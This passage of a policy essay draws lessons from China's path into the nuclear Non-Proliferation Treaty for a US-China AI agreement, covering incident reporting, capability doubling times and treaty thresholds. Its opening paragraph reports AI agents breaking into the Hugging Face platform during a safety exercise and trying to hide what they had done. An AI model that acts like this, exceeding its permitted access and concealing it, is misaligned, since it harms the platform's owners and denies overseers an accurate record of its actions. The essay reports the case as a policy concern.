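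The ring magnet sale also showed that a government may not know what its own companies are doing, or may prefer not to know. AI already presents this problem in both countries. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that act on their own), built with models from the American company OpenAI, broke into the Hugging Face platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Triolo points out that before either government could warn the other of such an incident, it would have to make its own companies report it. China issued regulations on nuclear exports five and a half years after joining the NPT. If the two governments likewise signed an AI agreement before regulating their own companies, the agreement would be close to useless in its early years.

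### How slow is too slow?

The nuclear timetable looks very long beside the pace of AI. One common measure of that pace is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length was doubling every 4.2 months. A month later, the AI company Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*. The average doubling time since 2019 is longer, at about seven months.

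If the length of task an AI system can manage doubles every four months, seven months contain 1.75 doublings. The length would therefore grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.75, or about 3.4, from one hour to nearly three and a half hours. The table applies the same calculation to three intervals in China's accession.

| Interval before accession on 9 March 1992 | Length | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth, doubling every seven months |
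|---|---|---|---|
| From Li Peng's announcement | 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| From Zhao's pledge | 8 years and 2 months | About 24 million times | About 16,000 times |
| From the treaty's opening for signature | 23 years and 8 months | 71 doublings | About 40 doublings |

The figures for the two longer intervals are not forecasts. A one-hour task would grow in eight years to some 12,000 years of full-time work, a nearly meaningless figure, and the trend will surely slow long before then. METR, the research group behind the measure, already considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Task length also does not measure danger. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. Even if the doubling time lengthened to two years, task length would grow about seventeenfold in the time China took to get from Zhao's toast to the treaty.

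An AI agreement that named a particular level of ability as the point of danger could be out of date before legislatures approved it, even if the legal work took only seven months, as China's did. Negotiators could instead let a technical body revise the thresholds. The NPT is a poor guide here, because each of its five nuclear powers can veto an amendment. An incident channel is less likely to go out of date, because governments can define an incident by the harm it does. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

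Delay also does harm when the thing being controlled can spread. Joining the treaty could not undo China's earlier help to Pakistan, which passed Chinese-language weapon documents on to Libya. A powerful AI model would be easier to pass on than those documents were.

The 24 years China took to join are a poor guide to how long an AI agreement would take, though, because for most of that time its leaders were not trying to join. Once France had announced its decision in June 1991, Li announced China's ten weeks later. AI diplomacy could move just as fast if leaders had a reason to hurry, and slowly if they did not, regardless of how quickly the technology was developing.

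### One state and one treaty

These lessons all come from China's dealings with one treaty, and China has behaved differently toward others. It was an original party to the chemical weapons convention, which opened for signature ten months after China joined the NPT. It was among the first to sign the test ban in 1996 but has yet to ratify it. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after the United Nations adopted it. The chemical convention alone would suggest that China joins promptly and accepts intrusive inspections when a treaty imposes the same rules on everyone. That lesson, though also drawn from one case, may be more useful for AI than any the NPT offers.

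China has also changed. In 1968 it was poor, isolated and in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and it barely traded with the United States. It is now one of the two leading countries in AI, with its own companies and proposals and an international organization in Shanghai. In 1985 Western governments could offer China reactors that it could not yet build. They have less to offer now, and Bessent has noted that Chinese companies are placing few orders even for the advanced Nvidia chip that Washington lets them buy.

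China's reasons for joining are also uncertain. If its leaders disliked being the last of five nuclear powers outside the treaty, the lesson for AI would be to sign up the other leading countries first. If they were protecting their access to the American market, the lesson would be to threaten to restrict trade. Acting on the wrong explanation could easily make an agreement less likely.

The case also attracts attention partly because China eventually joined the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never have, and North Korea left it. India complained of discrimination in 1968, as China did, but went on to build a bomb and win an exemption from the nuclear exporters' rules without ever signing. *AI and Arms Control* takes a sounder approach to military AI by comparing many past attempts at arms control, both failures and successes, to see what distinguished them.
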